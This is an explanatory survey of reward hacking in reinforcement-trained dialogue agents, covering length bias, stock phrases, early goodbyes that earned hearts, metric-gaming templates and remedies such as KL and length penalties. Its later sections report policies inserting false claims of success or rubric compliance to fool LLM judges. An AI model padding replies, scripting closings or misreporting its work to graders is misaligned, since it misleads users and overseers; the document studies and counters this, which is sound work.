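# Reward hacking through length and scripted content in dialogue agents, and the penalties and gates used against it

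## How dialogue agents are trained by reward, and what counts as hacking it

A dialogue agent is a language model that holds conversations, such as a chatbot, a tutor, or a practice partner for negotiations. Developers often finish its training with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a procedure scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score is only a proxy for the quality of the conversation, and a model can raise it without conversing any better. For example, engineers at Meta trained a chatbot partly on a prediction of which replies users would mark with a heart emoji, which users often do as a chat ends. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version that gave this prediction the most weight received 28% more hearts, but also began saying goodbye to people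 who had not finished talking.

Researchers call this reward hacking. Two forms of it recur in dialogue. In one, replies or whole conversations get longer or shorter because length affects the score. In the other, the model reuses phrases, reply structures or closings regardless of what its partner said. The remedies include penalties, which subtract reward for an unwanted feature, and gates, which grant one part of the reward only if another part reaches a threshold. Such crude tricks work because of how the agents are trained.

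### From a reply to a score

In reinforcement learning, the model under training is called the policy, a rule that turns the conversation so far into probabilities for the next reply. At each step, the training program takes a conversation history and randomly samples several replies to it from the policy. Each sampled reply, or each sampled conversation, is called a rollout and receives a score called the proxy reward.

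The classic source is a reward model. Annotators see two replies to the same message and pick the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices, usually with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y^{+} \succ y^{-} \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y^{+}$ is the reply the annotator chose, $y^{-}$ is the one they rejected, and $r$ is the score. If two replies have the same score, the formula predicts that each is equally likely to be chosen. A reply that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts $r$ until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores, so a score of 3 means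 nothing on its own. The formula also doesn't include the reason for a choice, so if the chosen replies in the data happen to be longer or warmer, $r$ can fit the choices by giving higher scores to length or warmth.

A reward model can be hacked even when it is highly accurate on held-out data. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, using Sudoku grids rather than dialogue because a program can check every grid. They planted 500 invalid grids, labeled "valid", among a million training examples. All 500 ended in the digit 7, and no other example did. The reward classifier trained on this data was right on 99.3% of held-out examples. A generator trained by reinforcement learning against that classifier ended about 85% of its grids in 7, and fewer than 15% of its grids were valid, yet its average reward rose above 0.8 out of 1. A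 generator trained only to imitate the same positive examples, including the planted errors, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. Held-out accuracy missed the problem because it measures performance on existing examples, while reinforcement learning trains the generator to produce new ones that the classifier overrates.

Scores can also come from an LLM judge, a language model instructed to rate a reply or a whole conversation. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) used one in *SOTOPIA-RL* to train agents for social tasks such as persuasion and negotiation. GPT-4o read each finished conversation and assigned every utterance a share of the credit for the outcome. A reward model then learned to predict each utterance's credit from the conversation up to that point.

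In training on whole conversations, a user simulator, again a language model, writes the human partner's messages. In some systems, its reactions also contribute to the score. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, warn that simulators built from a prompt alone tend to accept wrong answers or give away the right one. A policy can then earn reward by pleasing a simulator that is easy to satisfy.

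### From a score to an update

Many of the systems in this field turn scores into updates with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The policy writes a group of $G$ replies to the same history. Each reply's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of its group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} r_g$$

The update raises the probability of replies with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of replies with a negative one, while a clipping rule limits the size of each update. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 replies. *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (2026), which trains a conversational agent against a user simulator, uses groups of four, which are small enough to follow by hand.

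Suppose a user writes that they slept badly and have a job interview in the morning, and the agent generates four replies, A to D. All four give the same sound advice, but C and D repeat it in different words, and the reward model happens to score longer replies higher.

| Reply | Words | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| B | 45 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| C | 120 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
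| D | 130 | 2.0 | +0.5 |

The mean score is 1.5, so the update makes C and D more likely and A and B less likely. The calculation doesn't account for why C and D scored higher, so it reinforces whatever they share that A and B lack, which here is only length. The next group of replies will be a little longer on average, and the longest of them will probably score highest again.

Two details of the algorithm make this worse. When the score arrives only at the end of a reply, *DeepSeekMath* gives every token (a word or piece of a word) the same advantage, so the useful sentence in reply C and the padding after it receive equal credit. The original method also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose length barely affects the reward model's scores, and the four replies score 1.50, 1.50, 1.52 and 1.52. The division turns advantages of ±0.01 into ±1, exactly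 what the table's full-point gap would give. A weak length bias can therefore affect training as much as a strong one when nothing else separates the replies. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) leaves the division out.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group whose replies all score alike contributes almost nothing to the update, however bad the replies are. Similarly, if all four replies open with the same stock phrase and the phrase raises or lowers each score by a fixed amount, subtracting the group's mean score cancels that amount. Group comparison can therefore spread a phrase through a policy's replies, but it can't remove the phrase until a sampled reply happens to lack it.

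### What the KL penalty limits

The standard brake is a penalty on drift. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a reference model (usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning) and $\beta$ the price of drifting. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own replies, of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes each reply than the reference does. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the reason for it: the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model learned, where its scores deserve some trust.

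This penalty does little to discourage stock phrases, though. Suppose the reference model opens 1% of its replies with a particular word. If the policy raises that to 60% and changes nothing else, it adds about 2.1 nats of divergence (the unit when the logarithm is natural). With $\beta$ at 0.04, the penalty is 0.08 of a point per reply on average, compared with the full point that separated long from short replies in the table. The goodbyes appeared even though the Meta team used a KL penalty throughout.

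Experiments also give the penalty only weak support. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, varied the penalty and found that it acted like stopping training early. A policy that had moved a given distance had the same true quality with or without the penalty. They add that the result may be sensitive to their settings.

How far a policy can usefully drift depends on how much data its reward model was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive a limit and check it on reward models that they trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence allowed to the policy. Drift beyond about $\log M$ adds no further gain and risks hacking. Because the limit is logarithmic, doubling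 the number of comparisons raises it by only 0.7 nats.

Some researchers propose replacing the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training toward regions where small changes to the model have little effect and the reward model is more accurate, and reports better results than with a KL penalty. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) would measure drift in the situations a policy brings about as well as in the actions it picks. In a conversation, those situations are the histories that the policy's earlier replies have created.

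### One reply at a time, or a whole conversation

In single-turn training, the policy adds one reply to a fixed conversation history from a dataset, and that reply is scored. In multi-turn training, a user simulator answers each reply, the policy writes another, and the reward covers the whole exchange. Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling agent both ways. In their multi-turn version, the policy writes up to four replies and the reward model scores each in context. The mean score is the reward for the rollout, so all replies in a rollout share one advantage. *MIMESIS* (2026) follows the same general scheme. The policy reads the simulator's messages, but they are excluded from the training objective, so the update acts only on the policy's own words.

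Much of the training for multi-turn conversation happens one turn at a time. Yu and colleagues split their simulated conversations into history-reply pairs because that is more efficient. Meta's reward model took up to ten turns of history as input but scored a single response. The main counselling runs of Baldo and colleagues were also single-turn. Wang and colleagues call this "pseudo multi-turn" training and object that the policy is never trained to recover from its own mistakes. For example, a tutor that makes a mistake in its first message will face a confused student, but its training data contained only histories in which the tutor hadn't made that mistake.

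Yu and colleagues partly account for later turns in single-turn training by using reward labels from a judge that has read the complete conversation. Training with these labels reached 7.81 out of 10 on achieving the agent's goal. With labels from a judge that saw only the history so far, it reached 6.69, slightly below plain imitation at 6.76. Labels based on the full conversation help a policy choose replies that are useful later, but they don't expose it to the habits it would show by the fourth turn of its own conversations.

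### When a rising score counts as hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, which occurs when optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, and they prove that, across all stochastic policies, this is possible only if the proxy or the true reward is constant. Any proxy worth training on is therefore hackable in principle, so in practice developers have to check whether a given training run has started to hack it.

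The working test compares two curves. If the proxy reward keeps rising while an independent measure (a benchmark, judge or human rating that played no part in training) stalls or falls, the policy is hacking. Gao and colleagues set the pattern. They let one large reward model play the human annotators, had it label 100,000 pairs of replies, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimized policies against the small models while tracking the large one's "gold" score. The gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning it followed

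$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

with $d$ the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ constants for a given reward model. It peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$, and every further step away from the starting model costs quality. Baldo and colleagues apply the same test to their counsellor with MindEval, a benchmark of mental health support conversations. Under training on the reward model alone the benchmark peaked at 3.69 and had dropped to 3.37 by step 200, with the reward model's score still going up.

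A test for reward hacking depends on a second measure that is independent of the reward. Yu and colleagues swapped in five different conversation partners and five different judges, and the gains held. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4o, which had also supplied the training labels, rated their agent 0.97 points higher than an older method, while human raters put the gain at 0.48. Compared with their own simpler version, which rewarded only goal completion, the agent gained 0.60 from GPT-4o and 0.09 from the human raters. They conclude that no hacking took place, and the overall rise in human ratings supports this. But the 0.09 gain looks close to no improvement, even allowing for people and models using the scale differently.

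Flattery, or sycophancy, means telling users what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that preference data favouring agreement may strengthen it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, class both sycophancy and verbosity as exploitation of surface features, but padding and stock phrases, unlike sycophancy, don't depend on the user's views.

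The working test has to account for habits that are harmless in any single reply but do damage when repeated across many. In the runs of Baldo and colleagues, the opening "Okay", which is unobjectionable in a single counsellor's reply, spread to about 60% of replies. An annotator comparing two replies might correctly prefer the "Okay" version every time. Definitions and benchmarks that score quality one reply at a time cannot detect this problem, so the independent measure has to cover many replies together, or at least a long conversation.

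Longer replies can also be better. If someone asks how to dispute a hospital bill, a 60-word reply might cover only phoning the billing office, while a 200-word reply could add the deadline and the documents to ask for. If the independent measure rises along with length, no hacking has occurred, however long the replies get. A single training run can also add useful detail for a while and then start padding, and a plot of average length would rise through both phases without showing the change.

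Definitions differ on whether such a run counts as hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues count a policy as hacking only if its true reward ends up below that of the base policy it started from, partly because they don't want to call merely mediocre output hacked. If an agent starts at 3.0 on some benchmark, climbs to 3.7 and falls back to 3.4 while its reward keeps rising, it isn't hacking by their definition, but by the working test it has been hacking since 3.7. The working test is more useful for padding, since a padded answer usually still answers the question and may never score below the starting point.

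## Length as a shortcut

A policy takes the length shortcut when it gains reward by making its replies or conversations longer or shorter without improving them. Meta's chatbot shortened conversations by saying goodbye early, but in most reported cases replies grow longer. The extra reward can come from three sources. A learned scorer, such as a reward model or an LLM judge, may give long replies higher scores. A metric's formula may give longer text more chances to score. Or developers may reward length on purpose, hoping this will also lead to better answers.

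### Scorers that prefer long replies

By 2023 several teams had noticed that training on human preferences made replies longer, and most dismissed this as a side effect. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the apparent improvement came from longer replies in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preference data. WebGPT has people's comparisons of answers to general questions, Stack has answers to technical questions ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has multi-turn conversations in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse replies. Each run started from a supervised model, which had only learned to imitate example replies.

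| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per reply, before and after | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins over supervised model: trained on reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins over supervised model: trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Wins over supervised model: longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

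Comparing replies of similar length from before and after training separates the effect of length from other changes. On WebGPT, these replies scored almost the same, so nearly all of the gain came from writing more. On Stack, scores at similar length improved more, probably because answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded only length:

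$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target length $L$ was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A reply that hits the target scores 1, and a reply half that length scores 0.5. The formula does not depend on content, yet the policies trained on it beat the supervised model about as often as the policies trained on a reward model did. Simulated annotators built from OpenAI's models judged the comparisons.

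Singhal and colleagues warn that the simulated annotators may simply have liked long replies, but the last row of the table suggests that this doesn't fully explain the results. When the team sampled eight replies from the supervised model and kept the longest, the results on WebGPT and RLCD were longer than those of the length-trained policy but won only about half of their comparisons. So training on length must have changed something besides length. The team guesses that the KL penalty helped. Repetitive filler is improbable under the starting model, so a policy that has to stay close to that model can lengthen its replies with a smaller penalty by adding description. When the team removed the penalty on RLCD, the length-trained policy's replies grew from 98 to 163 tokens, and its win rate fell from 64% to 51%. The KL penalty therefore seems to help against crude padding, though it does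 little against a stock opening.

The preference data favored length only slightly. The longer reply was preferred in 56% of pairs on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. The reward models favored length more strongly. Across eight replies to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 on the three datasets, respectively. Singhal and colleagues attributed this to how reward models learn. The models learned little from most pairs and scored the two replies almost equally. They became confident on only a few pairs, mostly ones where the longer reply was preferred, and when they were confidently wrong, they had usually scored the longer reply higher.

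None of the remedies tested worked on every dataset. A direct penalty on length kept the reward from rising at all on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD it cut the average reply from 94 to 72 tokens, but those replies won only 44% of comparisons with replies from standard training. Balancing the preference data by length worked well on Stack, where replies shrank to 148 tokens and won 57% of the same kind of comparison. On RLCD, the scores of the reward model trained on balanced data still had a 0.62 correlation with length.

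Later researchers have tried to remove length bias from the reward model, or have replaced the reward model with an LLM judge and written criteria. Some newer scorers still favor length. In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) trained a model to answer questions about images, using scores from a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and found that the reward model scored verbose explanations above correct ones.

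Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) found in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* that written criteria don't prevent the problem either. They wanted a model that predicts what a person will say next in an everyday conversation. An LLM judge compared each predicted reply with the real one, giving up to 1 point for matching its meaning and up to 1 point for containing all of its information. Both the policy and the judge were copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model.

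The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 if the policy wrote out its reasoning before replying. Meanwhile the policy got worse at the task: the average log-probability it assigned to the real human reply fell from −3.56 to −4.4, and to −10.2 with reasoning. Training it simply to imitate the real replies raised this figure to −1.72. The measure penalizes a policy that has learned to write monologues, since such a policy assigns a low probability to any short human reply. But the judge-trained models also did worse in a blind test, in which two human annotators compared 100 replies from each model with what the person had really said. The starting model won 36.5% of these comparisons and the imitation-trained model 47.25%, while the judge-trained models won none.

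Gandhi and colleagues list the tricks that raised the judge's score:

- implausibly long monologues
- repeated affirmation of what the partner had just said
- needless clarifying questions
- several alternative replies, with the extra ones in parentheses
- word-for-word repetition of recent turns

The second criterion probably explains much of this. Suppose someone says they have a cold and can't come to dinner, and the real reply was an offer to bring soup. The policy has no access to that reply, but a monologue that offers soup, medicine, a lift to the doctor and a new date will include the right answer, and the criterion doesn't penalize the other offers.

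Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but that "introduced other hacks", which they don't describe. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was too expensive to use in training. This is encouraging but limited evidence for stronger judges, because no policy had been trained against Opus, which might have exposed its particular weaknesses. The small judge had also looked acceptable beforehand, when its scores on both criteria correlated with those of Opus at above 0.5 across 100 samples. That check failed to reveal the problem, as did the one for the Sudoku classifier.

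### Metrics that reward more words

Length can also raise a score through arithmetic, without any learned preference. The clearest example comes from emotion recognition rather than dialogue. In *AffectGPT-R1*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to watch a video clip and list the emotions of the person in it, using any words. A fair metric has to count "joyful" as a match for "happy", so the standard one groups words before comparing them. It reduces each word to its base form, merges synonyms, and then replaces each specific emotion with its core emotion from an emotion wheel, a chart that arranges specific emotions around a few core ones.

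What remains is a comparison of two sets of groups. Precision $P$ is the share of the answer's groups that the human labels also contain. Recall $R$ is the share of the labeled groups that the answer names. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

averaged over five different wheels. Suppose annotators labeled a clip "angry, anxious", and take a single wheel that files these words under anger and fear.

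| Answer | Groups | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| angry | anger | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| angry, furious, irritated, mad | anger | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| angry, anxious, sad | anger, fear, sadness | 2/3 | 1 | 0.80 |
| angry, furious, anxious, nervous, worried, scared | anger, fear | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The three extra synonyms in the second answer do not lower its score. A wrong guess lowers precision, but the third answer, which includes a wrong emotion, still scores higher than the single correct word. Under this metric, a model that is unsure which emotions apply does best by listing more of them. During training, the model's answers grew into long, redundant lists.

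Lian and colleagues responded by multiplying the score by a penalty factor whenever the number of words in an answer, $n$, exceeded the number of human labels, $m$. They tried three penalty strengths, and their follow-up, *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested them again.

| Penalty factor | Value for six words and two labels | Test score in *AffectGPT-RL* |
|---|---|---|
| $1/(n-m+1)$ | 0.20 | 67.60 |
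| $m/n$ | 0.33 | 67.79 |
| $\log m / \log n$ | 0.39 | 68.05 |
| none | 1 | 68.39 |

With any of these factors, the perfect six-word answer in the example earns less than the single word "angry". All three stopped the overlong lists. The strictest, in the first row, also made the reward deteriorate during training, so Lian and colleagues recommend the other two. Those two performed almost equally, averaging 68.05 and 68.00 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33 for the first. The logarithmic penalty, supposedly the mildest, is the harshest on clips with only one label, because $\log m$ is then zero and any answer of two or more words earns nothing.

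The penalties seem to reduce accuracy only slightly, since the model had scored 62.52 before reinforcement learning and kept most of the gain. The true reduction may be even smaller, because the test score uses the same formula as the unpenalized reward, and the long lists may have inflated the 68.39 scored without a penalty. Having people score the answers would settle whether the penalties reduce accuracy at all.

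A dialogue score has the same weakness if it checks replies against a list of required points but doesn't penalize extra material. Gandhi and colleagues' completeness criterion worked this way.

### Length rewarded on purpose

Models that reason through mathematics problems tend to write more as they improve, which makes it tempting to reward the writing directly. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, tried this with

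$$R_i = \frac{L_i}{L_{\max}} + c_i$$

where $L_i$ is the length of the response, $L_{\max}$ is the most the model can fit in its context window, and $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. The design looks safe, because a wrong answer can never earn more than 0 and a right one always earns more than 1. But when all the sampled answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, length is the only thing that separates them.

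Responses lengthened faster under this reward than under any other method the team tried, and accuracy fell. More and more responses hit the context window limit before reaching an answer. Three gentler methods, such as training only on questions where the correct responses happened to be longer, also lengthened responses and hurt accuracy.

The exception was a reward for "reasoning actions", which counted words such as "wait", "however" and "verify" up to a cap of 20. It lengthened responses without the same loss of accuracy. The cap was meant to keep the model from learning only to produce the keywords. A dialogue agent with a similar reward for empathetic words would also need a cap.

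Chen and colleagues conclude that length is a consequence of better reasoning and doesn't cause it. Their best evidence is a run with no length reward, in which a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a hard mathematics exam rose from 2% to 37% while its responses, initially around 500 tokens, grew longer. They also found that correct responses were much shorter than incorrect ones, averaging 7,634 tokens compared with 19,420 for one 7-billion-parameter model on the same exam. This is weaker evidence, since hard problems probably cause both long responses and wrong answers.

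A length reward can also lead to text with no content. Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025), in *Chart-RVR*, trained small models to explain their answers to questions about charts, and gave a full point to any response between 150 and 400 tokens long. Some models reached that length by adding newline characters or repeating the same step. Sinha and colleagues saw this mainly early in training, when a model used to short explanations was suddenly rewarded for much longer ones, and they warn that a run may never recover. They added half a point at 100 tokens, so that responses could lengthen gradually, and gave no reward to responses with more than five newlines in a row. A response that repeats the same sentence would still pass the newline rule.

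### When accuracy rewards make replies too short

The shortcut can also be to write shorter replies. When Gulhane and Indurthi rewarded accuracy in image-question experiments, the accuracy score rose while replies steadily shrank, often until they were incomplete. The findings of Chen and colleagues suggest that if correct replies are usually shorter than incorrect ones, a reward for correctness also favors short replies, even if length isn't part of the reward. An accuracy reward also gives no credit for explanations, so a policy can drop them without lowering its reward.

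Gulhane and Indurthi added a penalty that applies only to incorrect replies shorter than the shortest correct reply in the same group. If the correct replies to a question are 120 and 200 tokens long, an incorrect reply of 70 tokens is 50 tokens short and loses reward in proportion to that gap, up to a cap. An incorrect reply of 150 tokens is not penalized, and neither is a correct reply of any length. The penalty therefore discourages giving up early without rewarding padding in correct replies.

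It stopped the shrinking, but the effect on accuracy was mixed.

| Benchmark | Without length penalty | With length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 41.88 | 44.52 |
| MathVista | 67.40 | 68.00 |
| MATH-Vision | 25.92 | 24.08 |
| MMMU | 48.00 | 47.11 |
| MMMU-Pro | 32.08 | 31.56 |

Scores rose on two benchmarks and fell on three, and the average of all five stayed at about 43.1. Gulhane and Indurthi say that shortening the replies often made them less correct, but these figures show little decline. The short replies clearly lacked explanation, which a benchmark that checks only final answers can't measure. Explanation matters to a student or a customer even when the final answer is right.

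### Comparing quality at equal length

Developers can check whether a policy has improved in any way besides length by comparing replies of similar length. Singhal and colleagues sort replies from before and after training into 20-token length bins. Within each bin, they subtract the old average score from the new one, then average these differences, giving more weight to bins with more replies.

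Suppose short replies score 3 and long ones score 4, both before and after training, and training raises the share of long replies from 20% to 80%. The average score then rises from 3.2 to 3.8 entirely because more replies are long.

The method needs replies from both models in the same length bins. On WebGPT and Stack, training had lengthened replies so much that the bins barely overlapped. The team therefore trained further versions with triple the KL penalty, which kept replies on those two settings closer to their original lengths. In these runs, the share of the reward gain unrelated to length was 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. WebGPT again had the lowest share, though it was higher than the 2% in the original run.

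Singhal and colleagues binned the reward model's scores, which shows where the reward came from but not whether readers benefited. A test for reward hacking should bin human ratings or another independent measure instead.

Even then, a tie at equal length doesn't prove hacking. In the hospital-bill example, a trained policy's 200-word replies may be no better than the 200-word replies the old model occasionally wrote, but writing them more often is still an improvement. So developers also need to know whether longer replies to the same question were already better than shorter ones. Comparing the longest of eight samples with the same model's ordinary replies comes close to testing this. On WebGPT, the longest samples won only 48% of these comparisons, even though the simulated annotators may have favored length. Longer replies from that model were no better than its usual ones, but the reward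 model would have scored most of them higher.

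## Scripted content: stock phrases, closings and claims of success

A policy can also raise its score with scripted content, meaning phrases, reply structures or closings that it reuses across conversations regardless of what the user said. Some scripts exploit users' habits, such as sending hearts as a chat ends. Others exploit a weakness in a learned scorer, which may give the same sentence a high score after almost any message. Scripts can also exploit an LLM judge's instructions by claiming that the reply meets every criterion in them. These scripts need different remedies, because better instructions may get a judge to ignore such claims but won't change when users send hearts.

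### Replies that suit any conversation

By 2022 researchers had built automatic metrics to replace slow and costly human ratings of chatbots. Each metric is a model that reads the conversation so far and scores one candidate reply. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in six of these metrics by using each as the reward for training the chatbot Blenderbot. They trained it on three collections of conversations, ran every combination of metric and collection ten times, and kept the highest-scoring run.

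In 13 of the 18 combinations, the policy ended up giving the same reply to everything. In three it copied parts of the conversation back, sometimes changing "you" to "I", and in two it filled a fixed template with words from the conversation. The table shows the results on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations about emotional experiences. The metrics use different scales, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

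| Metric | What the policy learned to reply | Its score | Human replies | Copied conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderLM | "I'm so sorry to hear that. What happened…?" | 0.333 | 0.264 | 0.358 |
| MAUDE | "I wish I could go back in time and be a kid again." | 0.976 | 0.942 | 0.935 |
| ATT | "I felt SO SO ASHAmed of myself." | 0.731 | 0.120 | 0.054 |
| USR MLM | "I don't know what I'm going to do if it doesn't work out." | 0.912 | 0.384 | 0.885 |
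| USR Ret | parts of the conversation | 0.994 | 0.891 | 0.996 |
| USR Full | "I'm sorry to hear that", plus a noun from the conversation | 7.240 | 7.611 | 9.617 |

The learned strategy outscored human replies in 15 of the 18 combinations, and plain copying of the conversation, which needs no training, did so in 12.

A script that exploits a scorer can be bland or nonsensical, depending on the scorer. The first reply in the table would seem kind and attentive after many sad messages, and fails only when the person has already explained what happened or has good news. Other winning replies would not fit any conversation. On the other two collections, ATT gave its highest scores to strings of exclamation marks and swear words, which scored 0.435 and 0.813, while human replies scored less than 0.003.

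Deriu and colleagues had picked metrics that agreed reasonably well with human ratings. As with the Sudoku classifier, that comparison didn't include replies from a policy trained against the metric.

Copied text scored above 9.4 on USR Full in two collections, while human replies scored below 8. The training runs missed this easy exploit. The template they learned scored below human replies on both collections, so USR Full was described as more resistant to reward hacking than the other metrics. A search that finds no hack is therefore weak evidence that a metric has none.

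### Goodbyes that earned hearts

Meta's chatbot learned its goodbyes through training on the hearts that users gave its messages. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts as a training signal that came from the public instead of paid annotators. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart, but people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week, which suggested that hearts track satisfaction.

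The team trained its reward model on a million replies, after raising the share with hearts to 10%. The model seemed reliable because, across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts that each version produced among live users. But none of those versions had been trained against it. In its training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart.

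Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. They gave a helpfulness score a weight of 0.7 and a safety score a weight of 0.3 in all three, and varied only the weight on predicted hearts. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
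| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Both heart-trained versions also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline did. Reply length hardly changed, because length had almost no effect on the reward model's scores, as the team had checked beforehand. Apparently, a reward that can't be exploited through length can still be exploited through scripted content.

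In one conversation with the version at 0.3, a user typed gibberish several times and got a goodbye each time. Han and colleagues report visible hacking only in this version, but the version at 0.1 seems to show it too. That version accounts for more than half of the total rise in goodbyes, and in one sample it answers a user's greeting by saying how nice it was to chat and wishing them a wonderful day.

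This is a hack even though real people did send more hearts, because the hearts were only a stand-in for satisfaction. In ordinary use, a pleased user taps the heart when a good conversation ends and the chatbot says goodbye. The reward model learned to associate goodbyes with hearts, so the policy could raise its reward by saying goodbye even when the conversation hadn't been good.

But goodbyes probably explain little of the 28%. In 100,000 messages, the version at 0.3 says "bye" in about 2,080 more than the baseline does. If each of those messages is twice as likely as average to receive a heart, that adds one heart per thousand, or about two of the 28 hearts gained. This estimate is rough, because the doubling comes from older conversations and some closings don't contain the word "bye". Most of the other hearts may well have come from the more cheerful tone that the team also found,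 and the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Users may like a cheerful chatbot, in which case that part of the gain isn't a hack.

The fall in helpfulness is weaker evidence than it looks. The helpfulness score was part of the training reward, so it isn't an independent measure, and giving hearts more weight would make training optimize helpfulness somewhat less even if no conversations ended early. Comparing how many users of each version came back the following week would be a better test. Without that comparison, the case for calling the goodbyes a hack rests mainly on the transcripts, which are strong evidence because a user who has just said hello doesn't want to be sent away.

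### Claims of success written for a judge

An LLM judge reads the reply it is scoring, so a policy can include text meant for the judge. Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Qwen-AgentWorld* while training a model to imitate computer environments. The model reads another agent's command or click and predicts what the terminal, website or app would show next, rather than chatting with a user. A judge rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including factual accuracy and realism.

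The policy began inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and repeating key terms from the judge's prompt. This self-praise is easy to mistake for normal output because real software also prints success messages. A customer service agent could similarly claim success by closing every chat with "I'm glad we resolved that for you."

Zuo and colleagues responded in three ways:

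- A program, which no phrase can flatter, supplied a tenth of the reward by checking some predictions for correctness.
- The judge's prompt sorted the content by type and demanded an exact match wherever only one output was possible, so added praise earned nothing there.
- Only the text inside marked tags reached the judge, which kept praise in the policy's private reasoning from affecting the score.

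The second and third are hard to apply to open conversation, because a chat reply seldom has one right wording and the praise may be part of the reply itself.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, measured how far such claims can dominate a policy's answers. Their policies answered science questions, and a judge marked each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria specific to the question. One policy first learned to imitate answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to score as high as possible without mentioning it. They then trained this policy with reinforcement learning against the judge.

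A keyword search flagged 75.2% of this policy's answers after 600 training steps for claims about their own correctness or compliance. Asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, the policy described the derivation as though it had given one, said the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer full marks. A second policy wrote out formulas for the same question and scored 0.648.

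Wang and colleagues then told the same judge to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each criterion it marked as met. On regrading, the first policy's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Almost all of the drop came from the judge's new verdicts, and a further check that the quotations existed and had some substance removed only another 0.018. The judge had already been able to detect the missing content, but its original prompt had asked only for true-or-false verdicts without explanations. The result is encouraging, but the regraded answers came from a policy trained against the old prompt, and a policy trained against the new one might learn other phrases that earn credit.

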